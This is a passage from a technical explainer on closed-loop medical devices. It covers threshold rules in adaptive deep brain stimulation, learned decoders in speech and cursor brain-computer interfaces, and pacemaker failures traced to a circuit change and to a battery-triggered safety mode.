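Clinicians set thresholds for the brain signal and limits for the stimulation current, which is measured in milliamperes (mA). Medtronic's device offers a single-threshold and a dual-threshold mode. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes both in detail. AlphaDBS, made by the Italian company Newronika, uses a linear rule.

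| Rule | High signal | Signal between the thresholds | Low signal | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | Current goes to the upper limit | Does not apply | Current goes to the lower limit | 250 milliseconds |
| Dual threshold | Current rises towards the upper limit | Current stays where it is | Current falls towards the lower limit | 2.5 minutes up, 5 minutes down |
| AlphaDBS | Upper limit | Current in proportion to the signal | Lower limit | New value every minute |

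The single-threshold mode is fast because its designers wanted it to interrupt bursts of beta activity that last more than half a second. The signal must stay past the threshold for 200 to 500 milliseconds before the current changes, and a crossing on one side of the brain changes the current on both sides. The dual-threshold mode is meant to follow the slower rise and fall of medication over the day.

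AlphaDBS calculates the current directly from the signal. If β is the measured beta power, β<sub>min</sub> and β<sub>max</sub> are the thresholds, and *A*<sub>min</sub> and *A*<sub>max</sub> are the stimulation limits, then between the thresholds:

*A* = *A*<sub>min</sub> + (*A*<sub>max</sub> − *A*<sub>min</sub>) × (β − β<sub>min</sub>) ÷ (β<sub>max</sub> − β<sub>min</sub>)

If the current can range from 1.5 to 2.5 mA and the signal is a quarter of the way from its lower threshold to its upper one, the device delivers 1.5 + 1.0 × 0.25 = 1.75 mA. According to *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease* (Falciglia, Caffi and colleagues, 2025), the device first smooths the signal with a moving average with a time constant of 50 seconds. It also divides beta power by the total power between 5 and 34 cycles a second, so an increase in other rhythms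 within that range can lower the current even if the beta rhythm has not changed.

With the same limits and the same present signal, a dual-threshold device could deliver almost any current in its range. Suppose the current was at 1.5 mA when the signal rose above the upper threshold for one minute, then dropped back between the thresholds. If the current takes 2.5 minutes to cross the full range at a steady rate, it would have climbed by 0.4 mA and would stay at 1.9 mA. If it had already been at the upper limit, it would stay at 2.5 mA. To explain the present current, a clinician therefore needs to know what the signal did earlier, whereas under the linear rule only the last few minutes of the signal matter.

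### How clinicians choose the limits and thresholds

Stimulation limits are the main safeguard in all three rules, because they keep the current within a set range however the brain signal changes. Earlier experimental versions could reduce stimulation to zero, and in at least one study symptoms sometimes returned. In the ADAPT-PD trial of Medtronic's device, clinicians therefore set the lower limit while the patient was on medication, at a strength that still controlled symptoms. They set the upper limit while the patient was off medication, at the highest safe strength that controlled symptoms with few side effects.

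For the dual-threshold mode, they then derived the beta-power thresholds from the stimulation limits. They stimulated at the lower limit for 30 seconds and used the average beta power as the upper threshold, then stimulated at the upper limit and used the average as the lower threshold. The lower limit gives the upper threshold because stronger stimulation suppresses beta power. Since the thresholds depend on the limits, a clinician who later changes a limit may need to measure the thresholds again.

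Clinicians using AlphaDBS can use the thresholds to choose how much of the day the current spends at each limit. *Case report* (Isaias, Caffi and colleagues, 2024) describes a single patient whose clinicians aimed for intermediate values about 70% of the time. Over ten days, the current was at its minimum 13% of the time and at its maximum 18%.

### The ADAPT-PD trial

ADAPT-PD enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on continuous stimulation. Its main measure was "on-time", the hours a day with symptoms under control and no troublesome dyskinesia. Participants met the trial's goal if they lost less than two hours of on-time a day compared with continuous stimulation, so they could meet it without improving. The researchers added this cut-off after the trial had been designed. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that 91% of participants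 met the goal in the dual-threshold mode and 79% in the single-threshold mode, but these comparisons included only 40 and 35 people, respectively.

Individual results were mixed. Koeglsperger and colleagues count 22 patients who had more on-time in dual-threshold mode than on continuous stimulation and 13 who had less. In single-threshold mode, 13 had more and 16 had less. Adaptive stimulation caused no serious device-related harm, and nearly all side effects of stimulation disappeared while clinicians were still adjusting the settings. The trial is good evidence that people tolerate the rules when clinicians can find suitable settings for them, but weaker evidence that the rules are better than continuous stimulation.

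### Eight patients in Berlin

Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail how much work those settings take in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, they switched eight patients from continuous stimulation to the dual-threshold mode of Medtronic's commercial device. For seven of the patients, they first recorded beta power at home for about two weeks, then set the lower threshold at the 25th percentile of the daytime values and the upper at the 75th, as Medtronic advises.

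Patients needed 4 to 13 programming visits, about eight on average. One quit before the settings were finished because the remaining symptoms were too minor to justify the visits. Of the seven who completed the process, six stayed on adaptive DBS and one later returned to continuous stimulation because of persistent trouble with walking.

Patients rated their condition on a phone app up to six times a day. Average well-being rose from 5.9 to 6.7 on a nine-point scale, and the improvement was statistically significant in three of the seven patients. Ratings of general movement rose from 5.5 to 6.2, but this increase could be due to chance. Average dyskinesia and tremor did not change, although dyskinesia became significantly worse in two patients and better in one.

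These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Patients knew which mode they were in, and the adaptive period always came second, after months of extra attention from specialists. Patients also answered only about half of the questionnaires. Six patients stayed on adaptive DBS, which adds little to the evidence because Koeglsperger and colleagues found that people in ADAPT-PD were nearly as likely to choose an adaptive mode that gave them less on-time as one that gave them more.

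At the first visit after setup, stimulation in 6 of the study's 16 brain hemispheres had stayed at its upper or lower limit, so these patients' adaptive devices were in effect delivering a constant current.

Under the dual-threshold rule, the current can easily get stuck at one of its limits. Once it has risen, it comes down only if beta power falls below the lower threshold. In one patient's right hemisphere, beta power rarely did so, and the current stayed at the upper limit for most of the day. Busch and colleagues recommend raising the lower threshold in such cases so that the current can come down, though a clinician who sees too much stimulation might think of raising the upper one so that the current rises less often. In this patient, they raised both, the lower from 110 to 250 and the upper from 270 to 500 in the device's units. When the current stays at the lower limit, they recommend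 lowering the upper threshold. This matters especially in the morning, because beta power falls during sleep and the current falls with it.

Another patient had no home recording, so the clinicians set the thresholds from a short recording in the clinic. These thresholds were too high for daily life, so the current stayed at the lower limit while the patient still had symptoms. Final upper thresholds ranged from 225 to 3,160 across patients, so one patient's settings are little help in choosing another's.

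Thresholds that work at first may stop working later. In 3 of the 16 hemispheres, beta power drifted over several days and the clinicians had to keep adjusting the thresholds. Falciglia and colleagues also saw drift in four patients with AlphaDBS. After every recalibration, the patients' beta power moved so far over weeks or months that the current stayed at one limit for long periods.

### When movement raises the signal

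Adaptive DBS stimulates more when beta power rises, which should bring beta power back down. Movement can turn this into a loop that worsens symptoms. Suppose a patient's medication is at its peak and causes dyskinesia. The patient's real beta power is probably low, so the current should fall. But the movements add electrical noise to the recording, some of it in the beta band, so the device measures high beta power and raises the current. Stronger stimulation can worsen the dyskinesia, which adds more noise. The current then keeps rising until it reaches the upper limit.

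Four of the eight patients in Berlin had periods of dyskinesia during the adjustment phase, even though the current was following the measured signal properly. The clinicians made a live recording of one of these patients walking. Measured beta power rose, mainly because of noise, and the current rose with it, then fell after the patient stopped. The clinicians did not show directly that the extra current worsened dyskinesia, and they describe this as a possibility.

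For this patient, they controlled stimulation on both sides using only the signal from the right hemisphere, which was less prone to noise. They lowered the maximum stimulation so that a mistaken increase would do less harm. They also made the device wait until the signal had been high for 3.6 seconds before responding. This delay filters out brief jerks but not a long walk. Each measure has a drawback. For example, one hemisphere may not represent the other, and a lower maximum leaves less stimulation available when the patient needs it.

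Busch and colleagues also recommend testing the upper limit while the patient is on medication, when strong stimulation is most likely to cause dyskinesia. A limit that the patient tolerates in this test remains tolerable even if the device reaches its maximum at the wrong time.

Medtronic's device already had safeguards against such noise. Stanslaski and colleagues list signal averaging, a waiting time before each change and the slow ramp of the dual-threshold mode. Koeglsperger and colleagues judge that such safeguards do not deal adequately with movement. The ADAPT-PD results may understate the problem, because six of the 68 people enrolled did not qualify due to noise in their signal.

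NeuroPace's *RNS System Physician Manual* (2024) warns that shop theft detectors, airport security scanners and radio-frequency tags can also trigger stimulation by producing signals that look like brain activity. It advises patients to walk through the middle of security gates without stopping.

A person can learn the dual-threshold rule in a minute, and the clinicians in Berlin had chosen the thresholds and stimulation limits themselves. They had weeks of recordings from nearly every patient, and the manufacturer's engineers helped at the first sessions. The rule's effects still surprised them, because they depended on how each patient's signal would behave over several days, during movement and as the stimulation changed. The device's stored ten-minute averages revealed a current that had stayed at its limit, but the clinicians had to watch the signal live to find out that walking was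 raising it.

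## Decoders and controllers that are learned from data

Clinicians chose the thresholds in the Berlin patients' devices, but training sets the numbers in a learned model. Engineers choose only the model's form, its input signal and what counts as an error. The form they choose largely determines whether anyone can understand the trained model.

### A decoder small enough to read

Suppose a person with paralysis moves a cursor by imagining hand movements, while an implant counts the electrical spikes of nerve cells near three electrodes. During calibration, the person watches a cursor move and imagines moving it. This gives the engineers pairs of spike counts and cursor speeds, and a computer finds the weights that minimise the squared difference between the decoded speed and the real one. In this hypothetical case, the result is:

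*v* = 0.5*d*<sub>1</sub> − 0.3*d*<sub>2</sub> + 0.1*d*<sub>3</sub>

Here *v* is the speed to the right in centimetres a second, and each *d* is an electrode's spikes per second above its resting level. If the three values are 10, 4 and 2, the cursor moves right at 5.0 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 4.0 centimetres a second. Electrode 1 accounts for most of the movement. Anyone can also work out that if it failed, the sum would drop to −1.0 and the cursor would move slowly to the left.

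A Kalman filter adds memory to this sum. It predicts the current speed from the previous one, then moves that prediction a fraction of the way towards the speed the new spikes indicate. If the prediction is 2.0, the spikes indicate 4.0 and the fraction is 0.25, the new estimate is 2.0 + 0.25 × (4.0 − 2.0) = 2.5. This makes the cursor steadier but slower to respond. An auditor can still inspect every number in the calculation.

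Readable weights can still mislead, however. If two electrodes pick up nearly the same cells, weights of 0.5 and 0 fit the training examples about as well as 0.25 and 0.25, and chance variation in the data determines which pair the computer finds. An engineer can therefore learn from a weight how the decoder uses an electrode, but not how closely the activity of the cells near it is related to the movement.

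A recurrent neural network carries hundreds of internal numbers from one moment to the next. Ten extra spikes on electrode 1 might move the cursor to the right after one pattern of activity and to the left after another, so no single weight gives the electrode's effect. A transformer compares different moments of the recording and, for each input, recalculates how much each moment counts. Engineers can print every weight of either network, but they need separate explanation methods to estimate why it produced a given output.

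### From brain signal to sentence

Speech interfaces chain several learned models together. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) describe a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Strangers could no longer understand his speech. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in a part of the brain that coordinates speech, and cables carried the signals to computers on a wheeled cart.

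Every 80 milliseconds, a decoder estimates which phoneme, or basic speech sound, he is trying to make. A language model then uses statistics about which words tend to follow one another to assemble the phonemes into words from a 125,000-word dictionary. Two more language models pick the most likely sentence, and software reads it aloud in a voice modelled on how he sounded before his illness.

The language models correct many of the decoder's mistakes, but they can also override it when it is right. In a hypothetical example, the user tries to say "My lip hurts", and the candidate sentences differ in only one sound. The system multiplies how well each candidate matches the neural signal by how likely it is in English, so it can choose a more common sentence even when "My lip hurts" matches the signal better.

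| Sentence | Match to neural signal | Likelihood in English | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My lip hurts | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.095 | 28% |
| My hip hurts | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 71% |
| My ship hurts | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 1% |

The brain signal fits "lip" better, but people complain about their hips more often, so the system outputs "My hip hurts". Engineers usually set how heavily the language model counts by raising its figure to a power, which is 1 in the table. With a power below about 0.35, the system would output "My lip hurts", but the language model would also correct fewer errors. This setting therefore determines what the user appears to have said, and the user may not know it exists.

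The sentence is fluent and plausible, so a carer who hears it has no reason to doubt it. Errors are much easier to spot when the decoder has no language model. The decoder tested in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, 2026) had none. It got 23.8% of characters wrong, most often by misplacing the spaces between words, so anyone reading the text can see that it is unreliable.

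The man in the study could catch errors himself because he saw the words on a screen and could mark each sentence as correct or incorrect with an eye tracker. At first, however, the computer read each sentence aloud before he had marked it, and he could not control when it spoke until the 72nd of 84 sessions. He could also spell out names that were missing from the dictionary, which the system would otherwise have replaced with other words. To tell whether the decoder or a language model had caused an error, an investigator would need the stored phoneme estimates as well as the sentence. Card and colleagues measured phoneme errors separately to see how well the decoder works on its own.

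### How accurate speech interfaces have become

On the first day of use, after 30 minutes of training, the system decoded 99.6% of words correctly from a 50-word vocabulary. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, it reached 90.2% on the second day and 97.5% by the 15th session. It kept roughly that accuracy for the rest of the study, which continued for more than eight months after surgery. Two systems published in 2023 each needed about 17 hours of training data and got about a quarter of words wrong.

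These figures come from a task in which the man copied sentences from a screen, so the researchers knew what he meant to say. In free conversation they often had to ask him afterwards. In the 925 sentences whose intended wording they could establish, 3.7% of words were wrong. He rated almost 22,000 sentences himself and judged 52.9% fully correct and 32.3% mostly correct. If 3.7% of words were wrong at random, about 69% of ten-word sentences would be fully correct (0.963<sup>10</sup>). His lower figure may mean that the sentences with known wording were easier than the rest, that he spoke in longer sentences, or that he judged more strictly. Whatever the reason, a word accuracy above 96% did not mean that he could trust nearly every sentence.

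Results have improved since. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) lists a newer study by Card's group in which one person used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, including idle time, and produced 1.96 million words. The system reached 99.2% accuracy in copying and a speed of 56 words a minute, up from about 32 in the 2024 study. The user rated 92% of conversational sentences at least mostly correct, up from 85%, but the 92% includes sentences the user had corrected.

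Researchers are also trying to replace the chain with a single network that turns brain activity directly into sentences. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) cut the word error rate of this approach from 24.69% to 10.22%. According to *MAS-BIT* (2026), the chained design was still more accurate in that comparison. *MAS-BIT* set a new record for single-network systems in November 2026. If these systems become as accurate as the chain, engineers may stop producing a separate list of phonemes. Investigators would then lose the most convenient place to check whether a word came from the brain signal or the language statistics.

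### When an AI assistant helps to steer

A language model completes what the user seems to be saying, and an AI "copilot" does something similar for movement. It infers the user's goal from the situation and helps steer towards it, an arrangement called shared control. In its simplest form, the system blends two commands:

*u* = (1 − λ)*u*<sub>user</sub> + λ*u*<sub>AI</sub>

Here *u*<sub>user</sub> is the movement decoded from the brain, *u*<sub>AI</sub> is the assistant's proposal, and λ is the assistant's share of control, from 0 to 1.

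Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested two such copilots, one for a cursor and one for a robot arm. The system used electrodes in a cap rather than an implant, but the same kind of assistant could work with an implant. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes four participants, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. In one task they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other they used the arm to move four blocks to set positions, while a camera supplied the assistant with images of the table.

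The paralysed participant controlled the cursor 3.9 times better with the copilot, and the other three participants did 2.1 times better, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. He finished the block task in about six and a half minutes with the copilot but could not complete it unaided. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández points out that the study had only one patient and no control group, and that the tasks did not resemble daily life.

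Fernández also writes that the assistant helps without taking control away from the user, which is harder to establish. If a person can do a task only with the assistant, their success is not enough to determine how much of the movement came from them. One test is to replace the brain activity with random signals and see how often the assistant still completes the task.

The difficulty is greater for a single action. Suppose the decoded command is 2 centimetres a second to the left, the assistant's command is 6 to the right, and λ is 0.5. The cursor moves right at 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 6 = 2 centimetres a second and lands on a button that sends a message. The user may have wanted to send it, in which case the decoder misread the signal, or may have wanted to cancel, in which case the assistant overrode the attempt. The cursor's path would be the same in both cases. An investigator with a log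 of both commands could see that they disagreed, but would still have to ask the user which was right. Even the user may be unsure, because people adjust to the cursor as they watch it, so their later brain signals are partly a reaction to what the assistant did.

### Drift and decoders that retrain themselves

The signal for the same intention changes over weeks as electrodes shift slightly in the brain, tissue grows around them and nearby cells stop firing. In the three-electrode decoder above, if the resting rate of electrode 1 rises by 6 spikes a second, the decoder adds 0.5 × 6 = 3 centimetres a second to every movement, so the cursor slides to the right even when the user is doing nothing. Khanday found that signal degradation between sessions accounted for much of the variation in the speech decoder's performance.

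Engineers usually deal with drift by retraining the decoder. Card and colleagues combined data from many days to keep theirs up to date. On the 29 days when the man used the system only for his own purposes, he asked for recalibration three times because he noticed more errors than usual. Each recalibration took about seven and a half minutes and used 20 sentences that he copied from the screen.

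The system also retrained between these sessions. When he marked a sentence as correct, the system used it to adjust the decoder as he kept talking, so the model could change during a conversation. To reproduce an error, an investigator would need the exact weights in use when it occurred. A copy of the software or of last month's model would not be enough. Approval also becomes more complicated, because a regulator's evidence covers only the versions that were tested.

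Retraining can also reinforce mistakes. If a tired user marks "My hip hurts" as correct after trying to say "lip", the system trains on brain activity for an L labeled as an H. One such example among thousands would do little harm, but a user who regularly lets the same plausible error pass could make the decoder repeat it more often.

Engineers can instead freeze the weights, which makes an audit much easier but leaves the decoder exposed to drift. How soon drift becomes a problem varies. Card and colleagues cite a speech interface that another person with ALS controlled for three months without recalibration.

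### Learning when a leg is swinging

The same methods can help control stimulation. In *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease*, Louie, Balakid and colleagues (2026) tried to match stimulation to individual steps, because continuous DBS often does little for walking problems. The team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave five patients electrodes deep in the brain and on its surface. Each implant was meant to deliver full current while the leg on the opposite side swung forward and half the current at other times.

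A computer searched each patient's walking data for the signal that best identified the swing. It simulated frequency bands between 2.5 and 50 cycles a second at every recording site, with 15 thresholds for each. The researchers tested the top 20 candidates on the patient, then adjusted the best one by hand. This took an average of 6.4 visits of about five hours each.

The implant ran a simple rule with one frequency band and one threshold for each side of the brain. In one hemisphere, the search selected a band of 42 to 44 cycles a second, well outside the beta band that other adaptive devices use. A clinician can explain any change in current by saying that power in this band crossed the threshold. It is much less clear why this narrow band tracks the leg's movement, or whether it will continue to, because the search selected it only for how well it performed on the recordings.

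The detector's accuracy is hard to judge. Louie and colleagues report that it averaged 18.6% above chance, which they define as the share of time the leg spends swinging. That share is about 40% in ordinary walking, but their measure also counts correct detections that the leg is not swinging, so a device that never detected a swing would be right about 60% of the time. If the 18.6% refers to percentage points, the implants were no more accurate than that on average, although they did switch with the steps, which such a device could not do. The researchers had also chosen the bands using straight walking, and the detector behaved inconsistently when patients turned.

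Three patients then tried the system at home for 8 to 10 days on each setting, and neither they nor the assessors knew which setting was active. They reported fewer falls than with continuous stimulation (odds ratio 4.35, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 20.22), but one of the three never fell on any setting, so this result comes from only two people. Freezing episodes did not become less frequent, and patients were more likely to report worse stiffness. The researchers also tested the reverse pattern, with less current during the swing. It did not significantly reduce falls, but it lengthened strides by 4.7%, compared with 0.9% for the intended pattern. With so few patients, it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on detecting the swing at the right moment.

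Telling whether a patient is walking at all is easier. *At-Home Movement State Classification Using Totally Implantable Bidirectional Cortical-Basal Ganglia Neural Interface* reports high sensitivity and specificity for this in every hemisphere tested, though the most useful signals varied considerably between patients.

### When treatment changes the signal

A controller's own output can make a learned model less accurate. In *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease*, Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026) in Lausanne trained random forest decoders, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to tell sitting, standing and walking apart. For 18 patients without medication or stimulation, the decoders scored 66.5% on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity. When the same patients received their usual treatment, the score fell to 38.2%,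 not far above guessing among three options. Medication and stimulation had changed the brain rhythms the decoders relied on.

A single decoder trained on both conditions did not solve the problem. The researchers had more success with two decoders, one for each medication state, and a third model that estimated whether the medication was working and switched decoders accordingly. Anyone investigating an error would then have to determine whether the active decoder had decoded the activity incorrectly or the system had selected the wrong decoder.

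None of these random forests ran inside a patient. The implant could only monitor one frequency band on each side of the brain and change the current when the signal crossed a threshold, so the researchers used the decoders to help choose the band. EPFL's announcement, *When brain stimulation learns to walk with you* (2026), says that artificial intelligence continuously interprets the patient's activity. The rule in the implant was about as simple as those in devices already on sale, but a reader of the announcement could easily conclude that a complex model was controlling the current.

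### A pacemaker trained on examples

A controller can also learn its whole rule from examples. *Show, Don't Tell* (Komp, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) is based on the idea that heart specialists find it easier to recognise bad pacing than to write a complete specification. The researchers simulated 11,000 short records of a pacemaker at work, 5,000 correct and 6,000 with a missing or extra pulse. They trained a network to judge whether the latest action in a record was correct, and the best version scored about 0.96 out of 1. A second program then learned to pace a simulated heart by trial and error, using the first network's output as its reward.

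In tests of 50,000 steps in each of six heart conditions, the program delivered more than 10,000 pulses and made no errors. The researchers could extract what it had learned as a diagram of states with one permitted action in each. All eight training runs produced the same diagram, and a pacemaker designer checked it. Two steps in the diagram looked wrong because the program paced just after sensing a natural beat. The designer accepted them because a pacemaker has to pace when its timer runs out, and a natural beat can arrive just before then.

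This learned controller is easier to understand than many handwritten ones, mainly because it receives only eight yes-or-no facts, such as whether a timer is running. That allows at most 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible inputs. The examples it learned from came from an existing pacemaker model, not from clinicians, so the experiment showed that a program can recover a known rule in a simulation without electrical noise. Komp and colleagues state that current methods of this kind cannot guarantee safe operation.

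### What fits inside an implant

Power is the tightest limit. An implant with a 3 watt-hour battery that has to last ten years, or 87,600 hours, can use an average of only 34 millionths of a watt for sensing, computing, stimulating and communicating combined. A laptop processor that draws 10 watts would empty the same battery in 18 minutes. Rechargeable implants, such as the one in the UCSF study, can use more power, but the heat they produce must not damage the surrounding tissue.

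Memory and delay restrict the choice further. A threshold rule needs only a few stored numbers. A modest network with a million one-byte weights needs a megabyte of memory, and if it uses every weight once every 80 milliseconds, it performs 12.5 million multiplications a second. A language model with a billion two-byte weights needs two gigabytes. Someone using a speech interface can wait a moment for a sentence, but the gait controller had to change the current within 100 to 500 milliseconds, before the leg came down.

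Moving the computation outside the body avoids some of these limits, but Zhu, Shin and Shoaran (2021), in *Closed-Loop Neural Prostheses with On-Chip Intelligence*, point out that constant wireless transmission also uses power, adds delay and creates security and privacy risks. They favour running decision trees on the implant's own chip, partly because people can read them. One of their designs cut the delay in detecting seizures by a factor of 2.5, but it combined several trees, which are harder to follow than a single tree.

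| Learned component | Where it runs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Speech decoder and language models (Card and colleagues) | Computers beside the user | Research |
| Copilots for cursor and robot arm (UCLA Samueli) | Outside the body, with a cap of electrodes | Research |
| Gait detector (Louie and colleagues) | Inside an investigational implant | Research |
| Activity decoders (Scafa and colleagues) | Outside the body; a threshold runs in the implant | Research |
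| Learned pacing rule (Komp and colleagues) | Computer simulation | Research |

The approved heart devices and brain stimulators described so far run fixed rules, although the programming software for RNS already proposes detector settings by fitting them to a stored recording. NEO, the approved Chinese interface, very probably uses a learned decoder, because brain signals differ so much between people that engineers normally have to fit a decoder to each user.

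## How devices come to behave in ways their designers did not intend

Learned models are hard to inspect, but some of the best-documented cases of unintended behaviour come from pacemakers and defibrillators that run rules written by engineers. The cause can be the patient's heart, a redesigned circuit, an ageing battery or corrupted memory. In one large recall, a safety feature worked as specified but still put patients at risk, and the manufacturer's software update to prevent this was also faulty.

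### A loop between the pacemaker and the heart

A dual-chamber pacemaker can respond to its own returning beats in a loop called pacemaker-mediated tachycardia. The loop's speed depends partly on the atrioventricular delay, the time the device waits between sensing a beat in the atrium and pacing the ventricle.

The loop does not normally start, because the atrium has usually just beaten when the ventricle does and its tissue cannot respond again so soon. An early beat that starts in the ventricle removes this protection. Suppose the signal from such a beat takes 250 milliseconds to reach the atrium, and the atrioventricular delay is 150 milliseconds. The device senses an atrial beat at 250 milliseconds and paces the ventricle at 400. The paced beat also travels back up, so the cycle repeats:

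250 + 150 = 400 milliseconds, and 60,000 ÷ 400 = 150 beats a minute

An upper limit on the pacing rate slows the loop but does not end it. With a limit of 130 beats a minute, the device delays each pulse until 462 milliseconds after the last one, and the heart keeps beating at 130 even if the patient is sitting still.

Clinicians can stop the loop with a setting called the post-ventricular atrial refractory period, the time after each ventricular beat during which the device does not respond to signals from the atrium. This period has to last longer than the signal takes to travel back to the atrium. The table compares two values of this setting in a pacemaker with a minimum rate of 60 beats a minute.

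| Time after a paced beat | Refractory period of 200 ms | Refractory period of 300 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 250 ms | Device treats the returning signal as a new atrial beat | Device ignores the returning signal |
| 400 ms | Device paces the ventricle again | No pulse |
| 800 ms | Device paces the ventricle a third time | No pulse |
| 850 ms | Loop continues | Device paces the atrium, unless it has already beaten by itself |

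The longer refractory period limits how fast the device can pace the ventricle during exercise. The device cannot respond to a new atrial beat during the atrioventricular delay (150 milliseconds) or the refractory period (300 milliseconds). Together these last 450 milliseconds, so the device can match the atrium beat for beat only up to 133 beats a minute, compared with 171 for the shorter period. If the patient runs upstairs, the body needs more blood, but if the atrium reaches 140 beats a minute, every second beat falls in the refractory period and the ventricle drops to 70.

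Many pacemakers reduce this conflict by lengthening the refractory period for a single cycle after a run of rapid paced beats, since ignoring one returning signal is enough to break the loop. Holding a magnet over the device also stops the loop, because it makes the device pace at a fixed rate regardless of the returning signal. Adaptive DBS may form a similar loop if electrical noise from a patient's movements raises the current and the stronger stimulation then worsens those movements.

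### A pause that left no record

In January 2019, Medtronic recalled some dual-chamber pacemakers because they could briefly stop pacing. It had sold 156,957 of them worldwide since March 2017. In its letter to doctors, Medtronic (2019) traced the fault to a design change in an integrated circuit. The error occurred only if a "unique combination of events", which the letter does not specify, took place while the device was processing a sensed atrial beat.

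During the error, the pacemaker paced neither chamber. It also did not respond to a programmer, a home monitor or a magnet, so a clinician could not have restarted it by the usual means. Normal pacing returned as soon as the device sensed a natural beat in the ventricle. Most patients soon had such a beat, but those whose ventricles rarely beat without help could wait much longer, so the fault was most dangerous for the people who depended most on the pacemaker. When the recall began, Medtronic knew of four clinically apparent pauses in two patients. They lasted between 6 and 61 seconds, according to an alert from the British regulator, MHRA's *Implantable cardiac pacemakers* (2019).

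Medtronic estimated that a device in a susceptible mode had, on average, a 2.8% chance each month of a pause of at least 1.5 seconds. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one such pause in a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.028)<sup>12</sup> = 0.29, or about 29%

The true share of patients was probably lower, because the risk varied between patients. The MHRA warned that the risk rose significantly in atrial fibrillation, when the device senses many more atrial beats. If a tenth of patients had a monthly risk of 19% and the rest had a risk of 1%, the average would still be 2.8%. But only about 19% of patients would have a pause within a year, because many pauses would happen to the same people.

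Even so, the estimate implies far more pauses than anyone reported. If every recalled device had been in a susceptible mode, about 4,400 of them would have paused in a single month. The Heart Rhythm Society (2019), a professional body for heart rhythm specialists, pointed out that the device would neither detect nor log these episodes, so other patients may have had pauses without anyone knowing. Medtronic's *Dual Chamber IPG Circuit Error* (2019), a notice updated in May 2023, counts 38 confirmed events and gives a malfunction rate of 0.02%. That rate includes only pauses that someone noticed and confirmed, so it is a poor measure of how often the circuit failed.

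The pauses left some indirect traces. Medtronic analysed data from its home monitoring network to estimate how long they lasted. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records in *Class 1 Device Recall ATTESTA L DR MRI SureScan* (2019) that the company also prepared a letter for doctors whose patients' devices had shown evidence of a possible pause. A doctor looking only at the log would have had no reason to suspect a pause. The MHRA asked clinicians to pay attention to patients in whom they had previously suspected ventricular oversensing, in which a pacemaker counts stray signals as beats and withholds its pulses. The MHRA did not explain this request in its alert, but the two problems can look alike, so some clinicians may have mistaken the circuit fault for a problem with a setting.

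Until a software update was ready, Medtronic mainly advised switching patients to a mode that does not sense the atrium. This removed the risk, but the pacemaker could no longer follow the atrium's natural rate. Some patients could not tolerate the change, and replacing the device was not clearly safer for them. The company estimated the risk of death at 0.021% for leaving a patient in a susceptible mode until the update and at 0.027% for a replacement operation.

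The update, released in September 2019, could not change the circuit, so the error can still occur. But the pacing cycle now resets automatically, and the patient misses at most one beat.

### A safety feature with the wrong trigger

Boston Scientific's ACCOLADE family of pacemakers has a backup called Safety Mode. The FDA's *Pacemaker Recall*, a notice about the first recall of these devices in December 2024, describes it as an intended feature for when critical components fail. If the pacemaker resets three times within 48 hours, it switches permanently to simple pacing with settings that nobody can adjust, so the patient needs a new device.

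In some ACCOLADE pacemakers, the battery caused the resets. Variations in assembly could leave too little electrolyte between the battery's two poles, which raised its internal resistance as it aged. The voltage a battery supplies falls by this resistance multiplied by the current drawn. To take hypothetical figures, a resistance of 100 ohms lowers the voltage by 0.001 volts when the pacemaker draws 0.01 milliamperes, but by 0.5 volts when its radio draws 5 milliamperes. An affected battery could therefore power ordinary pacing but drop below the minimum voltage whenever the device used its radio. Three such drops in two days were enough to trigger Safety Mode.

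The three-reset rule is reasonable if repeated resets mean the main system is no longer reliable. Here the main system could still pace the heart, but the device switched to Safety Mode because of a communication problem. Routine checks often triggered the switch. According to Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025), Safety Mode typically began while a programmer or home communicator was reading the device.

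Safety Mode paces only the ventricles, at 72.5 beats a minute, with strong 5-volt pulses. These settings should keep most hearts beating in an emergency, but they suit some patients badly. The device senses between the lead and its own metal case (unipolar sensing), so it can pick up signals from the chest muscles. Because it counts signals as small as 0.25 millivolts, it may mistake muscle activity for a heartbeat and withhold pacing. Boston Scientific describes this effect as well documented and says that asking a patient to tense the muscles in the clinic does not reliably show who is at risk. Safety Mode also turns off the magnet response, so a clinician cannot use a magnet to force the device to pace.

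In a study by Caughron and colleagues that Boston Scientific cites, 52% of at-risk patients whose pacemakers entered Safety Mode had major complications, which included fainting, injuries from falls, pauses in the heartbeat and death. By September 2025, the company had counted 1,360 cases of Safety Mode from this cause among about 1.84 million pacemakers distributed, or 0.07%. But the problem appears only when a battery has about four years or less left, and many of the devices were still too new to have reached that point. The company put the rate in the worst-affected group at 3.27% after just under ten years.

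The battery fault may have been visible before it reached patients. According to Law Street Media's *The Deadly Tick-Tock of a Pacemaker Recall*, a March 2026 New York Times investigation found from company records and inspection documents that batteries had failed unexpectedly in factory tests for years.

### An update with faults of its own

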